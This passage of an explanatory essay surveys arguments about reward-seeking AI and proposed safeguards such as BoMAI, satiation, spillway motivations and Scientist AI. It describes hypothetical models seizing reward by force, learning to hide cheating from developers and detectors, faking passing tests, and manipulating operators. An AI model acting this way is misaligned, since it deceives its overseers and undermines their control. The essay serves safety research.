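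The last danger, the one in premise 4, is what Mallen calls *outcome enforcement*. A model that could easily overpower people may find it more reliable to take its reward by force than to depend on them for it, because people change their minds and might soon replace it with a better model. Mallen shares some of the scepticism that wanting reward in one episode would lead directly to world takeover. But he thinks a model that was still a fitness-seeker when it could easily take over would be at high risk of doing so. He also doubts that models that capable would still be fitness-seekers, because competition and reflection may have given them larger goals by then.

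So premise 4 is much less general than it first appears. It is weak for a model that cares about short episodes and can get its reward by doing what people ask. It becomes stronger as the model's horizon, power and distrust of people grow. Neither the contented-agent objection nor Mallen's reply includes a measurement of where a real model would stop cooperating.

### What remains after training away visible reward-seeking

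Developers who notice that a model is seeking reward will probably try to train this out of it. Suppose they catch nine in ten clumsy attempts to cheat and one in ten careful ones. Because they penalise clumsy attempts more reliably, training may teach the model to cheat more carefully. The model then passes more of their checks, but they can't tell from this whether it has become honest or better at hiding its cheating.

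Steven Byrnes makes a similar argument in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). In training, a penalty for lying works the same way as a penalty for getting caught lying. Each time the model gets away with a lie, the rewards fit the rule "don't get caught lying" better than the rule "don't lie". Byrnes argues that the model could learn the former even though the latter is simpler, because reinforcement learning already teaches programs rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when they turn blue.

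Byrnes also doesn't think developers can solve the problem with traps that tempt a model to misbehave. If guards catch and punish a prisoner several times for trying to escape, he learns which escapes fail, but he still wants to leave. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards dead, he will leave. Byrnes recommends using such traps to check a model, but not as the main way to give it good motives.

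His argument is mainly about future systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. He doesn't claim that training on human ratings has made today's chatbots want to escape, but he is more worried about training on tasks whose answers are checked automatically.

Mallen says the selection could lead a reward-seeker to distrust honest tests. Training could also favour a schemer or an influence-seeker, which avoids doing anything that would make developers withdraw it. Any of these would look better than the original model. Developers who keep finding misalignment have to deploy a model they know is misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors.

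Developers can keep some of their best checks out of training, but this isn't enough if they keep adjusting the training until the model passes those checks. They also need to understand why a change worked. They could use what they find as evidence for slowing down, which would be easier with a reward-seeker that misbehaves openly than with a schemer that doesn't. Nobody has shown how often adjusting training in this way turns a reward-seeker into something worse. The claim that it does is still a prediction about what training favours, as is Turner's contrary claim.

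Most proposals for making a reward-seeker safe are also still only arguments. One has a mathematical proof, but the proof applies only to an agent that no computer could run. Another has a reported trial, which consists of two conversations with a chatbot.

### Confining the agent to one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), an agent designed so that it should have no use for power in the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the room's only door ends the episode.

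The design depends on the order of events:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then the episode is over and the operator has already given all its rewards.
4. Nothing that happens outside can therefore raise the reward it cares about.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent would keep doing its task even if it were omniscient and knew exactly how to take over.

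The agent learns partly from a human mentor, who chooses its actions for an entire episode whenever the agent expects to learn enough from the mentor's choices. It consults the mentor less and less as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires the possibilities the agent considers to include the true description of the world. Nobody can build such an agent, because it would in effect have to simulate the whole world, along with many alternatives.

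The safety guarantee also holds only in the limit, after the agent has learned enough. Until then, the agent might wrongly believe that events outside the room can change its reward, which would give it a reason to influence them. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, gives only an explicitly informal argument for its safety during this period.

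Sealing the room does not make the agent's work any better. The agent could still persuade the operator to type a 1 for a convincing but useless answer, and the operator might then take that answer outside and act on it. The agent has no reason to seek or prevent the resulting harm. But the design shows that a highly capable reward-seeker need not have a reason to seize power, provided that its episode really ends when the door opens.

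### Guarding the reward

Developers could instead let the agent work in the world and make its reward very hard to steal, as Bostrom proposed with his secret strings of numbers. *Reward button alignment* quotes another part of his proposal, which would limit the agent's desire for more reward. The first string would give the agent 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of what was left, and so on.

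Suppose the strings are worth 100 points in total, 99 for the first and 1 for all the later ones together. If cooperating carries a 1% risk of losing each string, the agent expects 99 points from cooperating. If rebelling carries a 2% risk of losing the next string but guarantees every later one, the agent expects 0.98 × 99 + 1, or about 98 points, from rebelling, so it cooperates. After it receives the first string, it faces the same choice again with one point left to gain.

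With the same numbers, the scheme would also fail if the agent distrusted its owners enough. If it thinks cooperating carries a 5% risk each time because they are unreliable, it expects only 95 points from cooperating and does better by rebelling.

The scheme depends on developers being able to give an AI such a precisely limited goal, and Byrnes points out that they don't know how to give a modern AI a chosen final goal. He also mentions requiring several people to agree before releasing a string. That might not stop a very capable agent, since if it can manipulate one person, it may be able to manipulate several.

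### Giving the agent what it wants

In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen proposes removing the model's reason to seize reward. Developers would give it nearly all the reward it wants as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. He compares the desire for reward to hunger, which isn't a virtue but is compatible with being a good person. Most people would steal only if they had no honest way to eat.

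Developers would first have to find out how much they need to offer the model. Mallen suggests looking for an offer that the model values as much as a 99% chance of getting what it most wants among the things they can easily provide. If the model has no other dangerous motives, it should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 99% of its confidence that the developers will keep honoring the offer. A model that is 80% confident they will honor it would need about a 79% chance of success.

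Mallen identifies three ways this could fail:

- The model may have other goals that no cheap payment satisfies. If a tenth of its motivation is a desire for power, satisfying the other nine-tenths leaves the desire for power in charge, though the model would still have its payment to lose.
- It may be nearly certain that it can take over, or wrongly think so.
- It may not believe the developers, who control most of what it knows.

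A satisfied model might also stop trying, since the desire for reward may be what makes it rerun its code after the tenth failed test. Further training might restore its effort, but could also make it want more reward than the developers can easily give. Mallen also sees a possible benefit: a satisfied model that otherwise wants to help could stop worrying about its score and do honest work on problems that nobody can grade. A model that still craves reward might be less reliable when nobody is watching or when it has a chance to take reward for itself.

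Mallen tried the procedure informally on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model mostly denied having such preferences. It reluctantly chose an option in one sample and refused both in the other. Mallen admits that he worded one of the two offers badly. The trial shows that asking a model may not reveal what it wants, but it didn't test whether giving the model what it wants would make it safer. Mallen doesn't expect the method to restrain a vastly superhuman AI.

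### A harmless outlet for reward hacking

Paying a model works only if its cheating comes from a desire that payment can satisfy. In Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders Woodruff and Mallen propose instilling such a desire on purpose. A spillway lets excess water escape from a dam through a safe channel. Similarly, if flawed grading is going to reinforce some bad motive, developers could try to choose that motive in advance.

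One proposal is for developers to teach the model, before reinforcement learning begins, to want a high score on the current task according to whatever scoring rule they describe. They could do this with synthetic documents, or by explaining the motive in the document that sets out how the model should behave. If the model then cheats during training, it should do so because of this motive, and training should strengthen this motive while leaving the others unchanged. Inoculation prompting has a similar purpose but works through the prompts used during training.

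At deployment, developers tell the model that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. Suppose it can't get a program to pass its tests, but knows a command that would end the tests early and make them appear to pass. In training it would use the command to get the score, but in deployment it will get the score anyway, so it can try to repair the program and admit failure if it can't.

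For these proposals to work, the motive would have to stay the same throughout deployment, concern only the current episode, and respond only to the developers. The model would also have to believe what they tell it. The o3 experiments are somewhat encouraging, since the late checkpoint became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But those beliefs came from thousands of documents, and no copy learned that its score was guaranteed.

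Woodruff and Mallen are unsure whether any good motives would survive alongside the new one. A model that wants a high score can pass alignment training to get that score, without acquiring the values its developers are trying to teach. Some cheating may also be a reflex, like always using the same command when tests fail, and a guaranteed score wouldn't stop that. Making score-seeking acceptable could increase cheating in training, and could produce a model that plans more coherently than one with a jumble of bad habits. Woodruff and Mallen wrote that experiments were under way, but reported no results with the proposal.

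### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Byrnes thinks the problem is rewards that depend only on an AI's visible actions or the state of the world. He calls these "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that studied behaviour and ignored thought. They include game scores, ratings of a chatbot's answers and nearly every other reward in the technical literature. No such reward will penalise misbehaviour that is hidden well enough.

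*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* contrasts behaviorist rewards with the kind it proposes underlie human kindness and morality. On this theory, simple circuits in the brain produce reward based partly on what a person is thinking. So a person can feel bad about planning to betray a friend, even if the friend would never find out. An AI with a similar reward would be penalized for the plan itself, so hiding the plan from people wouldn't avoid the penalty.

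To build this, developers would need to recognize bad plans inside a network. They could look for evidence in the model's written reasoning and use tools that examine its internal workings. Mallen considers such oversight valuable because it may catch what behavioural checks miss, but also fragile. The selection problem would return if developers trained the model against a detector of bad thoughts, because training may favour thoughts that the detector doesn't recognize, even if the model never tries to fool it.

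A reward that depends on an AI's thoughts isn't necessarily safe either. Curiosity is one example, and Byrnes thinks it makes alignment harder. His evidence for the kind he considers better comes from his theory of the human brain, not from a trained system, and he concedes he hasn't worked out exactly how his pessimistic argument fails for it.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose building what they call Scientist AI instead of a reward-seeking agent. One part forms theories about the world, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is supposed to have no goals of its own. It could help human scientists, and it could also check other AIs by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause serious harm. If the office assistant asked to change the software that logs its button presses, Scientist AI would estimate the risk,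 and a separate rule would block the change if the risk was too high.

The design assumes that training can produce a system that predicts accurately without wanting its predictions to be correct. Ring and Orseau's predicting agent did want correct predictions and could act, so it made its observations easier to predict. Developers would have to make sure that a predictor never gained anything by choosing an answer for its effect on the world.

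People could also turn the predictor into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask which action is most likely to make a billion dollars and carry out the answer. The predictor would still have no desire for money or reward, but together they would pursue a goal with superhuman skill. Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI as a research direction and did not test a finished system. It would also be less convenient for companies that want an assistant to book flights rather than estimate how likely a booking is to succeed.
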